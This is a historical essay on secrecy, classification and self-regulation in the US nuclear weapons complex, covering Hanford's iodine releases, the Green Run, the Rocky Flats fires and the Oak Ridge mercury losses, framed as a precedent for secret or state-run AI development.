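# Secrecy in the US nuclear weapons complex as a precedent for secret or state-run AI development

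## How secrecy and self-regulation worked in the weapons complex

The US nuclear weapons complex is the group of government-owned plants and laboratories that design, make and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium, and Rocky Flats in Colorado shaped plutonium into bomb parts. The Army built the first of these sites during the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took them over in 1947, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has run the complex since 1977. Some people now want frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) to be built by the state or in secret. The weapons complex was both state-run and secret for more than forty years, so its history is evidence of how these conditions affect safety. The strength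 of that evidence depends on which of the complex's rules or habits made it less safe.

### Information that is secret from the start

Under ordinary classification, government information is unclassified until an official judges that its release would harm national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

The U.S. Congress created a separate category for nuclear information, called Restricted Data, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had decided it could publish without harming "the common defense and security". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which replaced the 1946 act, added weapon design to the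 definition but otherwise changed it little.

So all information on the subject starts out as Restricted Data, and only an official act can remove it from that category. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a detailed account of the rules, concludes that the government cannot make information Restricted Data but can only release it. Such information is usually called "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies to private citizens too. A physicist with no government job could work out something about bombs at home and, without a clearance, have no right to keep the notes.

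The law may not reach as far as the phrase "born secret" suggests. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* traces nuclear secrecy back to the Manhattan Project, writes only that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that such information is born secret, in a passage quoted by Physics World. The government has gone to court against an uncooperative private party only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a preliminary injunction, then dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Since 1998, DOE regulations have required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data, which looks much like ordinary classification. DOE first made such a decision in 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes.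 Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) listed that as the latest use of the power and called the policy constitutionally questionable.

For safety, the breadth of the definition matters more than its reach into private life. Congress made no exception for information about health hazards, and "production of fissionable material" plausibly covers the fuel, the chemistry, the rate of output and the waste. The 1954 Act loosened the test for release from no adverse effect on security to no "undue risk", and added "public understanding" to the reasons for spreading information. These changes eventually led to the release of a great deal of information, as Quist notes, but someone still had to make the case for releasing it.

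### Clearances and compartments

A security clearance was one of two requirements for access to Restricted Data. Under the 1946 Act, a contractor had to agree in writing to deny each employee access to the data until the FBI had investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had approved. After 1954 the AEC issued a full "Q" clearance and a limited "L" clearance for Confidential material.

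Access to secret information also required a need to know. Under the Manhattan Project's rules, even people with a clearance could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, applied this policy, known as compartmentalization, even to paper and hardware. His staff split up blueprints, spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers, and had some equipment made and assembled in different places. The idea came from outside the Army. Civilian science administrators at the National Defense Research Committee had adopted it in 1940. According to Quist, they did so to persuade the armed services that professors could keep secrets.

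Scientists complained about compartmentalization almost at once. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had started the bomb effort, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept the Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British colleagues, who talked to each other more freely, pointed this out in 1941. Szilard also admitted that he and others deliberately broke the rules because obeying them slowed the work. He had quarreled with the Army, but the committee's secretary later conceded that officials had probably taken compartmentalization too far.

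The harm to safety is harder to document. Quist mentions an incident at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge in which compartmentalization allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction. The mechanism is plausible because some hazards are visible only to a person who knows what is happening at two points in a process, and compartmentalization was meant to make such people rare.

### The owner set the safety rules

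The 1946 Act made it illegal for anyone but the AEC to own a plant that could produce a bomb's worth of fissionable material in a reasonable time. It did not require the AEC to operate its plants itself, and private companies ran them under contract, among them DuPont and then General Electric at Hanford, and Dow and then Rockwell at Rocky Flats. These operating contractors hired the workers and ran the production lines in government-owned buildings.

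Under contract terms set by Congress, contractors had to report to the AEC, submit to "frequent inspection by employees of the Commission", and obey the AEC's safety and security regulations. Congress also gave the AEC the power to set standards "to protect health or to minimize danger". Once a year, the President set the amount of fissionable material to be made. The AEC therefore had to meet the President's production target while also writing the safety standards, sending the inspectors and deciding what to do about their findings.

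The government reimbursed contractors' costs and paid them a fee on top. DuPont, which did not want to look like a war profiteer, accepted a fee of one dollar for Hanford. In later decades, DOE paid some contractors, including Rockwell, partly through award fees, whose size depended on the department's periodic grades of their performance. A company paid this way will care about whatever its customer grades. If the customer is worried about output, a safety problem that slows production is bad for both of them.

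Indemnities removed another source of pressure. The government had promised from the start to cover its contractors' liabilities, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the AEC explicit power to indemnify them against public claims after a nuclear accident. Few firms would have taken on an unmeasured and partly secret risk without this protection. But it meant that no private insurer with its own money at stake had to inspect the plants. It also gave the AEC a direct interest in fewer people filing claims.

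The 1954 Act added an Inspection Division to find out whether contractors, licensees and the AEC's own staff were complying with the law and the rules. Congress let the Commission choose and pay the division's director. The FBI, which did not answer to the AEC, kept responsibility for the provisions already assigned to it, including those on crimes involving secrets. Outside investigators could therefore look into a leak, but the AEC normally investigated unsafe practices itself.

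The main outside body with a right to know about the programme was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members from both houses of Congress. In its *Second Semiannual Report* (1947), the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that important parts of the programme could not go into a public document and that it discussed them with the Joint Committee "at appropriate times". This was real oversight of a kind, but the committee's members could not repeat in public what they had heard, and as a group they generally wanted more weapons.

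### What the 1974 reform left out

By the early 1970s the AEC's double role had become hard to defend in civilian nuclear power, where it both promoted and licensed reactors. Congress broke up the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of commercial plants. The weapons sites, along with the power to classify and declassify atomic information, passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in January 1975 and then to DOE, which absorbed that agency in 1977.

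The sites had never needed licences. The 1954 Act required "persons" to get a licence to run a production plant, but its definition of a person covered any "Government agency other than the Commission", which left the Commission's own plants exempt. The 1974 law kept weapons production outside the new regulator's reach. The sites therefore had no outside inspector, and the public had no licensing process through which to get hearings or court review. Congress reformed the regulation of power stations only, although the argument for reform, that a body should not police a programme it is trying to advance, applied at least as well to plutonium plants.

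Environmental law was the other way in for outsiders, and DOE argued that it did not apply either. The important statute was the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste. DOE relied on two pieces of its text:

- RCRA does not apply to activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act where applying it would be "inconsistent" with that Act. DOE held that permits, state inspectors and public reports on waste were inconsistent with its own authority over safety and with the protection of Restricted Data.
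- RCRA's definition of waste leaves out "byproduct material", which the 1954 Act defines as radioactive material produced, or made radioactive, in the course of making or using fissionable material. Much of what the plants threw away was ordinary solvent or acid contaminated with something radioactive, and DOE treated the mixture as exempt.

DOE's reading had some basis, since Congress had plainly meant to leave something to the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress had also let the President exempt a particular federal site from RCRA when the country's paramount interest required it, which would have been odd if the most sensitive sites were already exempt. A federal court rejected DOE's position in 1984, but old habits continued. *Hot Water* (Connor 1989), a piece hosted by a group that campaigns on Hanford, reported that congressional auditors had found the site in breach of parts of RCRA that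 its own managers seemed to accept as binding. Energy Secretary John Herrington had by then promised that the department would start obeying environmental law.

### Classification, withholding and self-regulation

People who write about the complex tend to call three different practices "secrecy", and the differences matter for the AI comparison. Classification is the legal marking of information so that only cleared people with a need to know may see it. Withholding means keeping unclassified information from the public by refusing to release it, saying nothing or giving false reassurance. Self-regulation gives the body that runs an activity the power to set and enforce its safety rules.

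Self-regulation, classification and the withholding of unclassified information can each exist without the others. Before 1974 the AEC regulated its own civilian reactor programme with much of the paperwork in public view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside regulator, licenses private plants that make fuel for Navy reactors, where much of the work is classified, and uses inspectors with security clearances. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1994 after press reports about government-sponsored radiation tests on people. It found that from about 1950 agencies seldom classified research on human subjects but still concealed important information about it.

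In the early AEC, however, officials used classification as a means of withholding. A memo of April 1947, which Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes, told staff to mark as secret any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The notes to ACHRE's chapter on secrecy show how far the idea spread:

- For a few weeks in 1947 the declassification staff counted routine checks on plant workers, and accidental exposures to plutonium, as "human experiments".
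- That September the AEC's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed grading as Confidential all documents that gave information on "known medical or public health hazards".
- The AEC's insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch worried that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

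The last of these is unsurprising for an agency that paid its contractors' claims. ACHRE thought the rules clearly allowed classification for reasons other than national security, but it also noted that some officials may have believed that bad publicity itself threatened national security, because it could stop the programme. That belief is probably more dangerous than cynicism, because an honest person can hold it. A presidential order of 1951 limited classification to the needs of national security, but it didn't affect secrecy based on a statute.

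In a 1981 amendment, Congress gave DOE legal authority to restrict certain unclassified information, including the design of production plants, if its spread could reasonably be expected to help someone steal nuclear material, sabotage a plant or build a bomb.

### A reading from a Hanford stack

Suppose a technician at Hanford in 1948 measures the iodine-131 leaving the stack of a building where workers dissolve reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Iodine-131 is a short-lived radioactive isotope that settles on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. The example is hypothetical, but the rules of the time would have determined most of what happened to the measurement.

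The technician's iodine reading very likely counted as Restricted Data as soon as it was written down, and there was a legitimate reason for that. The amount of iodine in the stack depended on how much fuel the plant dissolved and how long the fuel had cooled. *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, a National Academies panel's review of a later study of radiation doses around Hanford, noted that analysts could calculate releases from the daily operating records. A foreign intelligence service with enough stack readings could try to reverse the calculation and estimate plutonium output.

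A radiation reading at Hanford goes to General Electric's radiation staff, who are cleared and need it for their work. It also goes to the plant's managers, the AEC's Hanford office and, perhaps in summary, Washington. The Joint Committee can ask for it if someone there knows it exists. Everyone who routinely sees it either runs the plant or is responsible for its output. Cleared workers in other buildings breathe the same air but don't see the reading, because they don't need it for their jobs.

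Nobody outside the site saw the readings. County doctors had no clearance, the state health department had no authority over the site, and dairy farmers downwind had no licence hearing to attend. Employees took a serious risk if they told outsiders. According to High Country News, workers in Hanford's early years signed secrecy oaths and lost their jobs if they went public. If a company doctor wrote up the readings as medical research and asked to release them, the paper might go through the insurance branch first. ACHRE found that classification ruled out any public notice or discussion of the Green Run, an intelligence experiment in which Hanford deliberately released iodine in December 1949.

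The AEC's written policy was less severe. *Control of Information*, a statement of that policy, put as much emphasis on publishing non-critical information as on protecting the rest. Macuglia, a historian of news reporting on Hanford, disputes that the public was kept wholly uninformed, and points to many published stories about accidents and waste at the site. But those stories could not give readers the figure for emissions from the stack, and without it families could not work out their own doses.

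That number may have stayed in the files for 38 years. ACHRE reports that in February 1986 DOE made public 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations in response to requests from activists. Some of the stack measurements were still missing. At a meeting that the National Academies panel held in Richland, the town next to the site, members of the public said they feared that DOE was still hiding data on secret releases. To the best of the panel's knowledge, the operating records were complete and analysts could reconstruct the releases from them.

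## What happened at Hanford and Rocky Flats before 1980, and what the public was told

### Uranium solution at Oak Ridge

The best-known story of compartmentalization putting workers in danger comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked during the war at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The story is probably about the same near miss at Oak Ridge that Quist mentions. Feynman told it in a talk some thirty years later, and he enjoyed a good story, so the dialogue may not be exact.

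As Feynman tells it in *Los Alamos From Below*, the Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, and his colleague Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos, but eventually let him go. In the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They did, and they didn't know it could start a chain reaction.

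The Army had considered this danger without accounting for the effect of water. Its officers knew that a bomb took about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, so they concluded that the plant was safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a chain reaction needs far less uranium in solution. Feynman guessed a tenth as much, then corrected himself to a hundredth. Modern safety limits for a single batch are about 20 kilograms for the metal and a little under 0.8 kilograms in solution, so the true ratio is between his two guesses. The likely result of an accident was a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, not a nuclear explosion, although Feynman talks about the plant blowing up.

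Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found things that Segrè had missed. For example, Segrè had noticed one lot of boxes but not a large lot stored against the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff rules to follow without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that people could not obey such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given that explanation. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The remedies were simply to put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space out the boxes. The plant's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the next plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up.

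Other sources partly support the outline of Feynman's account. According to *Searching for a response* (2019), a historical paper on his wartime electronics work, Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a page on the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, describes drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons at the Y-12 plant. Feynman's recollection is the only source for the conversations.

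If he remembered correctly, compartmentalization helped create the hazard. The people who understood the danger were in New Mexico, and the people handling the uranium did not know enough to ask them about it. Once somebody raised the matter, getting an exception to the rules took five minutes. But sharing the knowledge did not permanently remove the danger. In June 1958, after the industry had understood these hazards for years, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to significant doses of radiation.

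### Iodine from the Hanford stacks

The people running Hanford knew about the hazard. ACHRE found that radiation safety staff quickly identified iodine-131 as the most immediate danger. When workers dissolved reactor fuel in acid, most of the radioactive by-products stayed in the liquid, but the iodine escaped as gas through the stack. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting the fuel cool for three months before dissolving it would have removed nearly all of it, but delaying the plutonium that long was not acceptable in 1945.

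ACHRE puts the releases from 1944 to 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 to 20 curies of iodine-131.) An early phase of the later research produced a lower figure of 450,000 curies over three years, including 340,000 in 1945, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear news service. The National Park Service gives a total of 739,000 curies for 1944 to 1972. If that total and ACHRE's figure are both right, more than nine-tenths of the iodine came out by the end of 1947.

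The drop came from decisions made inside the weapons program. When the AEC took over in 1947, it had an advisory panel review safety at its plants, and the panel concluded that the risk accepted in wartime was "no longer appropriate". Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and in 1948 began installing scrubbers and filters to take iodine out of the exhaust. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen by a factor of 1,000 from their wartime peak. This is evidence that a secret, self-regulating organization can improve its own safety. But families downwind had already received most of the iodine, and they did not learn about it for about forty years.

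Hanford's managers hid the iodine contamination from local farmers. In 1946 they wanted to know how much radioactive iodine farm animals were taking up, so they sent out a biologist, Karl Herde, under a false name as a Department of Agriculture official. Two security agents went with him. Herde told farmers that he was testing an instrument for judging the health of livestock, and he held the probe over the animals' thyroids when their owners weren't looking. He later explained that news of a regional iodine problem would have had a "tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive substances the survey might detect had possible military significance.

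The same two reasons for secrecy, security and public relations, recur through the following decade. In 1948 the AEC wrote a pamphlet on radioactive waste, and the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's pollution controls might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The AEC released the pamphlet anyway in 1949, without specific numbers, to calm what it called "possible latent hysteria". In 1954 Herbert Parker, who had long run radiation safety at Hanford, warned that it might become necessary to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. He and others worried about public relations, and there was also concern that contamination figures would reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making. For many years Hanford did not publish the figures or a warning about the fish.

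Officials had measured the contamination of the river and withheld the results partly on security grounds. The concern about revealing plutonium output was valid, but it applied to the measurements. A plain warning to anglers would probably have revealed little beyond the fact that the river was contaminated.

### The Green Run

The release of December 1949 was deliberate. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production by detecting the gases that plutonium plants give off. In test flights at Hanford, aircraft could not detect the emissions from more than two miles away because of the plant's new pollution controls. On 25 October, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to produce a larger release.

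Early on 3 December, Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so this "green" fuel held roughly 600 to 1,400 times as much of it as it would have after normal cooling. The scrubbers, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine, were off, and about 8,000 curies went up the stack. ACHRE says this was almost certainly Hanford's largest single-day release, though it was only about 1% of the total for the peak years.

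The plan called for steady wind and strong dilution before the plume touched the ground. The weather did not meet these conditions, but Jack Healy, a Hanford radiation scientist, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The plume stayed over the area for several days. Monitoring teams found up to 400 times the permitted long-term level of radioactivity on plants, and about 80 times the limit in animal thyroids. Parker reported a "negligible" risk to personnel but added that his staff would resist doing it again.

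Nobody warned the public. At an ACHRE hearing in Spokane in 1994, Lynne Stembridge of the Hanford Education Action League complained that people downwind had never heard about measures that could have protected them. In 1949, officials could have told people to stay indoors with their windows closed. The most important measure was to keep children off fresh local milk, but a warning could not have included it because scientists worked out that route of exposure only shortly afterwards.

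ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret. It also pointed out that the government can disclose a danger without revealing the purpose of the activity that causes it, as it did when it announced many bomb tests but kept the bomb designs classified. The committee did not feel able to judge whether the same had been possible at Hanford.

It did look for signs that the experiment had been useful, and found few. The Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence do not mention the Green Run, and a 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods includes it only in a list of occasions when a certain instrument was used. The Green Run stayed classified until the 1986 document release. Goodman, a physicist who studied the government's intentional radiation releases, notes that officials acknowledged the intelligence purpose only in 1993. That November, GAO's *Nuclear Health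 and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, covered the Green Run and other planned radiation releases.

### The search for health effects

The National Park Service blames the Green Run for increased cancer rates and other long-term illness among people downwind, but ACHRE thought the health effects were quite limited. The best evidence on Hanford's iodine releases as a whole comes from two large research projects that followed the 1986 release of documents.

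Researchers on the dose reconstruction project used Hanford's operating records to estimate how much iodine had left the stacks, where the wind had carried it, how much had settled on pasture, and how much had reached children of different ages through cows' milk. Each estimate could be wrong, and the researchers had almost no milk measurements from the 1940s to check their model against. John Till, who chaired the panel overseeing the work, said after the first phase that the releases were "significant enough to strongly justify a thyroid dose study".

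The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study (HTDS) applied these methods to individuals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded it, and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle carried it out. By CDC's account, the team drew 5,199 birth records from seven counties and located 3,440 people who were willing to take part and could supply the necessary data. CDC's *HTDS Guide* says that all of them had been young children when the releases were highest, and that many came from the places with the highest doses. Each person had a full thyroid examination and answered detailed questions about where they had lived.

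The study had no unexposed control group and instead compared people from the same region who had received different estimated doses. If Hanford's iodine had caused disease, disease should have been more common at higher doses. *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002) covered all types of thyroid disease, a disease of the neighbouring parathyroid glands, and abnormalities visible only on ultrasound. In every case the rates were about the same whatever the dose. CDC cautioned that this doesn't prove the radiation had no effect, and concluded that any increase in risk is probably too small for the best available methods to detect.

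Critics attacked the study's statistics and the confidence with which CDC and the team first presented the findings. According to DoveMed's *Draft Report*, a copy of the announcement, CDC had released a draft in 1999, earlier than planned, because of public interest, and sent it to the National Academy of Sciences for review. The Academy's reviewers thought the study was well designed but concluded that the team had probably overestimated its chances of detecting an effect. One reason is that the doses were estimates. Random errors put some heavily exposed people in the low-dose groups and some lightly exposed people in the high-dose groups, which tends to make any real relationship between dose and disease look weaker. Thyroid cancer is also rare, and only about twenty participants had it.

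Another dispute concerned fallout from bomb tests in Nevada, which had also exposed these children to iodine-131. One reviewer, in comments that CDC published with the team's replies, expected some readers to argue that the team should have added the fallout doses to the Hanford doses. The team had instead tested whether fallout was distorting the results. Studies of children in Utah, Nevada and Arizona did find an association between Nevada fallout and thyroid tumours, so iodine-131's ability to do this kind of harm is not in doubt.

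The Hanford result is good evidence against a large excess of thyroid disease that rose with dose. It is much weaker evidence against a few extra cancers, and it provides no evidence about diseases outside the thyroid and parathyroid glands.

Many of the people the thyroid study concerned did not believe its results. Tom Bailie, who farmed near Hanford, had shown the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) a map of a "death mile" where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. While the study was still under way, ACHRE predicted that people like him would not trust any federally funded study, however good, so because of the secrecy even reassuring results would not reassure them. When the results came out in a medical journal, HealthDay's *No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found* also predicted that they would not convince everyone who had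 grown up there.

### Leaking waste tanks

Iodine-131 decays within months, but much of the other waste from dissolving fuel lasts for decades or far longer. Hanford's early staff thought that it could be stored and dealt with later. They put the most radioactive liquid into underground tanks, each a concrete shell with a single steel liner. The site eventually had 149 of these tanks, and by the end of the 1950s its operators knew that some leaked. For years, DOE listed 67 tanks as known or suspected to have leaked and put the total loss at about a million gallons. That volume is uncertain because operators often had to infer a leak from a small drop in the liquid level.

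The largest leak came from a tank called T-106, which lost about 115,000 gallons over some seven weeks in the spring of 1973. Workers had taken readings that showed the level falling, but the people who should have reviewed them had not done so, a failure that classification does not explain. The AEC disclosed the leak within weeks and investigated it, but it also assured the public that the waste would stay in the dry soil well above the groundwater. The AEC had too little monitoring deep under the tanks to justify much confidence in that, and DOE did not accept until 1997 that waste from the tanks had reached groundwater.

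The AEC was less open about criticism of its overall waste policy. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee told the agency that some of its practices put cheap operation ahead of long-term safety. The report was not classified, but the AEC did not publish it. It became public in 1970 after Senator Frank Church of Idaho pressed for its release.

### Two fires at Rocky Flats

Plutonium metal reacts with the oxygen and moisture in air. A solid lump reacts slowly, and the heat escapes. Shavings and powder have much more surface area for their weight, so they can heat up faster than they cool and catch fire on their own at room temperature. Rocky Flats machined plutonium on lathes, which steadily produced shavings. When shavings burn, they turn into a fine oxide dust. Plutonium's radiation cannot get through skin, but dust that lodges in the lungs irradiates them from inside, possibly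 for years.

Workers therefore handled the metal in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, and fans drew the air through filters before it left the building. Fires were difficult to fight because water slows neutrons, as Feynman had explained at Oak Ridge, so hosing down a room full of plutonium could start a chain reaction.

On the evening of 11 September 1957, plutonium ignited in a glove box in Building 771 at Rocky Flats, and the box's plastic windows burned. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out, so firefighters risked using water, which worked. By then the fire had reached the exhaust system. It breached the building's air filters, according to *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats*, a paper from a later study sponsored by the state of Colorado.

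Officials knew that night that they had lost filters and that smoke had left the building. They did not know how much plutonium the smoke carried, because they had no usable measurement from the stack for the worst of the fire. Decades later, the state's researchers had to estimate the release from environmental samples taken around that time and a model of how the smoke had spread. The AEC acknowledged a fire but told the local press, with no good basis, that no contamination of any consequence had spread. The wider public did not hear about serious contamination from this fire until after the next fire.

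That fire broke out on 11 May 1969 in the connected Buildings 776 and 777. It started in a glove box and spread along the production line, burning plastic and the fibreboard shielding that the plant had installed to protect workers from radiation. Firefighters again had to resort to water. The damage ran to tens of millions of dollars, and the AEC had to ask Congress for money to rebuild, so it could hardly have hidden the fire. It announced the fire and maintained that little or no plutonium had left the site.

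This time the reassurance was roughly right about the fire itself, though that may have been luck. Len Ackland, a journalism professor who wrote a history of the plant, told High Country News that the fire "almost went through the roof" and that a breach would have caused a "Chernobyl-type disaster". The comparison is loose, since Rocky Flats had no reactor full of short-lived fission products to release. But a hole in the roof would have let plutonium smoke escape past the filters, upwind of a large city.

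### The drums, and Martell's soil samples

The worst contamination near Rocky Flats came from a field, later known as the 903 pad, where Dow stored steel drums of waste starting in 1958. According to the City of Westminster, a Denver suburb near the plant, there were more than 3,500 drums, many of which corroded and leaked. The liquid of most concern was lathe coolant contaminated with plutonium. It soaked into the soil, and wind carried the soil east.

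Plant staff knew about the leaks by 1964 at the latest. Their clean-up made matters worse for a time. According to the state's *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data*, removing the drums disturbed the ground, and the highest releases to the air came in 1968 and 1969. The plant covered the area with asphalt later in 1969, but neither Dow nor the AEC told the neighbours about the leaks or the releases.

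They found out because of the 1969 fire. Edward Martell, a chemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, had spent years studying fallout from bomb tests. He belonged to a group of local scientists who doubted the AEC's assurances and asked it to test soil outside the fence. When that request failed, Martell and his colleague Stewart Poet collected samples themselves. Bomb tests have left a little plutonium in soil everywhere, so they compared their samples with the amount expected from fallout alone. They found up to hundreds of times that amount just east of the plant and several times that amount in parts of Denver.

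Martell's group made the results public in early 1970, and he and Poet published a paper on them in *Health Physics* in 1972. The AEC did its own sampling and confirmed that there was plutonium off the site. Officials then disclosed that most of it had come from the leaking drums, not the 1969 fire, and argued that the amounts were harmless. The state's later research supports them on the source. RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, a summary by the firm that did much of that research, lists routine operations, the 1957 fire and the drum area as the main sources of the plutonium that neighbours inhaled, and does not include the 1969 fire.

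Official secrecy could not effectively hide the plutonium in this soil, because anyone with a good radiochemistry laboratory could dig up samples at the fence and test them. But the AEC and Dow had kept quiet about the leaks and had not looked hard for contamination off the site, and nobody else looked for more than a decade. Similarly, in 1973 Colorado's health department found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, downstream of the plant in water that supplied the town of Broomfield. Plant officials at first denied that they could be the source, but the plant had released the tritium by accident.

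### The memorandum of April 1947

For most of these events, the surviving evidence of motive is sparse or mixed. The clearest written statement of motive is the AEC memo of 17 April 1947, which gave public opinion and lawsuits as reasons to keep human experiments secret.

The full text of the memo, which a blogger reposted in *U.S. AEC document* (2012), is less than a page long. Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote it to an official at Oak Ridge named Fidler. Three papers on such experiments were marked only "restricted" and were up for declassification, and Haywood wanted them raised to "secret". He also asked for a check on whether any copies had gone to the Department of Commerce or other outsiders. He exempted papers on radioisotopes as medical treatment, which were good publicity. He did not mention a foreign enemy or a military use for the information.

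The AEC's record on plutonium research makes an innocent explanation difficult to accept. During and just after the war, doctors working for the bomb programme injected patients with plutonium to study how the body handled it. In December 1946 a senior medical officer judged that the existing rules allowed the release of one report on this work. ACHRE found that an AEC declassification officer overruled him in February 1947, warning of a "devastating lawsuit" and the resulting publicity. In July 1947 a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, reported that the laboratory's biology and health directors thought releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused. A fuller report from 1950 became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

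Haywood's order did not cover stack gases, tanks or drums, so it cannot explain why officials kept quiet about those. Closer evidence comes from another programme that released radioactivity outdoors. From 1949 the Army scattered radioactive metal over the Utah desert to test radiological weapons. A briefing memo for President Truman described the risk as negligible and argued that the public should not be told because it did not truly understand radiation. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the tests' safety panel, also thought the hazard was slight. He worried about the uranium prospectors searching Utah with Geiger counters and wanted them kept away from the site. He then suggested a low-key announcement of the tests before somebody stumbled on them, but officials turned him down.

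## How the hidden record came out, 1983 to May 1989

### Missing mercury at Oak Ridge

The first big disclosure of the 1980s concerned mercury, which is not radioactive. From 1953 to 1963, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used mercury to separate lithium-6, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. The plant received about 24 million pounds of mercury, according to *Evaluation of Y-12 Mercury Releases* (2012), a study by the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR). Shriver and Cable report in *Government Reveals Oak Ridge Mercury Releases* that mercury regularly leaked from the pipes onto the people working below.

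In 1977 an internal report by plant staff listed 2,437,752 pounds of mercury as lost or not accounted for. Known losses made up 557,053 pounds of this, most of it to East Fork Poplar Creek, which runs through the town. The plant's records did not account for the other 1.9 million pounds. The report did not establish that the full total had escaped, though people have often treated it that way. *The Risks at Oak Ridge* (Thompson, 1986), for example, said the plant had illegally released all of it.

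In 1983 a task force reduced the gap to about 1.3 million pounds. It suggested that about 500,000 pounds had never arrived, because clerks had counted 76-pound flasks without weighing them and some came in leaking or partly empty. It also halved the estimate of how much had gone into the creek, but added losses from several large spills onto the ground. A later study for the state of Tennessee put the losses to the environment at 795,000 pounds, and ATSDR thinks the true figure might be higher.

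Outsiders found signs of the mercury contamination before DOE disclosed it. In December 1981 Steve Gough, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, collected plants along the creeks with his brother Larry, a geochemist at the U.S. Geological Survey. One sample contained more mercury than the Survey's laboratory had ever measured in a plant. The brothers hoped to propose a joint study. According to Shriver and Cable, Oak Ridge's director of environmental sciences instead asked for the samples, reportedly without a covering letter, which Gough took to mean there would be no official record. Gough complained of harassment and left his job in June 1982.

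That November the state found mercury in the creek's fish and put up signs warning people not to eat them. The same month the *Appalachian Observer*, a weekly about a year old, asked DOE under the Freedom of Information Act to declassify its mercury data. The paper's editor, Slavin (2018), says the state's regulators never made such a request, because DOE and its contractor, Union Carbide, had told them the data were classified. DOE released a censored copy of the report on 17 May 1983, six years after staff wrote it and twenty years after the lithium process stopped.

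Some of the report may have deserved protection. In 1977 the plant classified its figures for the mercury it had sent back unopened and the mercury still in its equipment. A foreign analyst could perhaps have used those to estimate lithium output. It is harder to see what an enemy could have learned from the amount in the creek. The report's legal status is also unclear. ATSDR calls it classified, but Shriver and Cable say it was marked "business confidential", which is not a national security classification. Both could be right about different parts of it. The state's regulators had no way to tell, since they couldn't see the report.

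A local history from the plant, Y-12 (2012), defends the silence by saying that the Cold War required secrecy and that staff kept the information to themselves until the rules changed. This is a reasonable defence of the staff, who could have gone to prison for leaking Restricted Data, but it doesn't explain why DOE waited for a small newspaper to ask.

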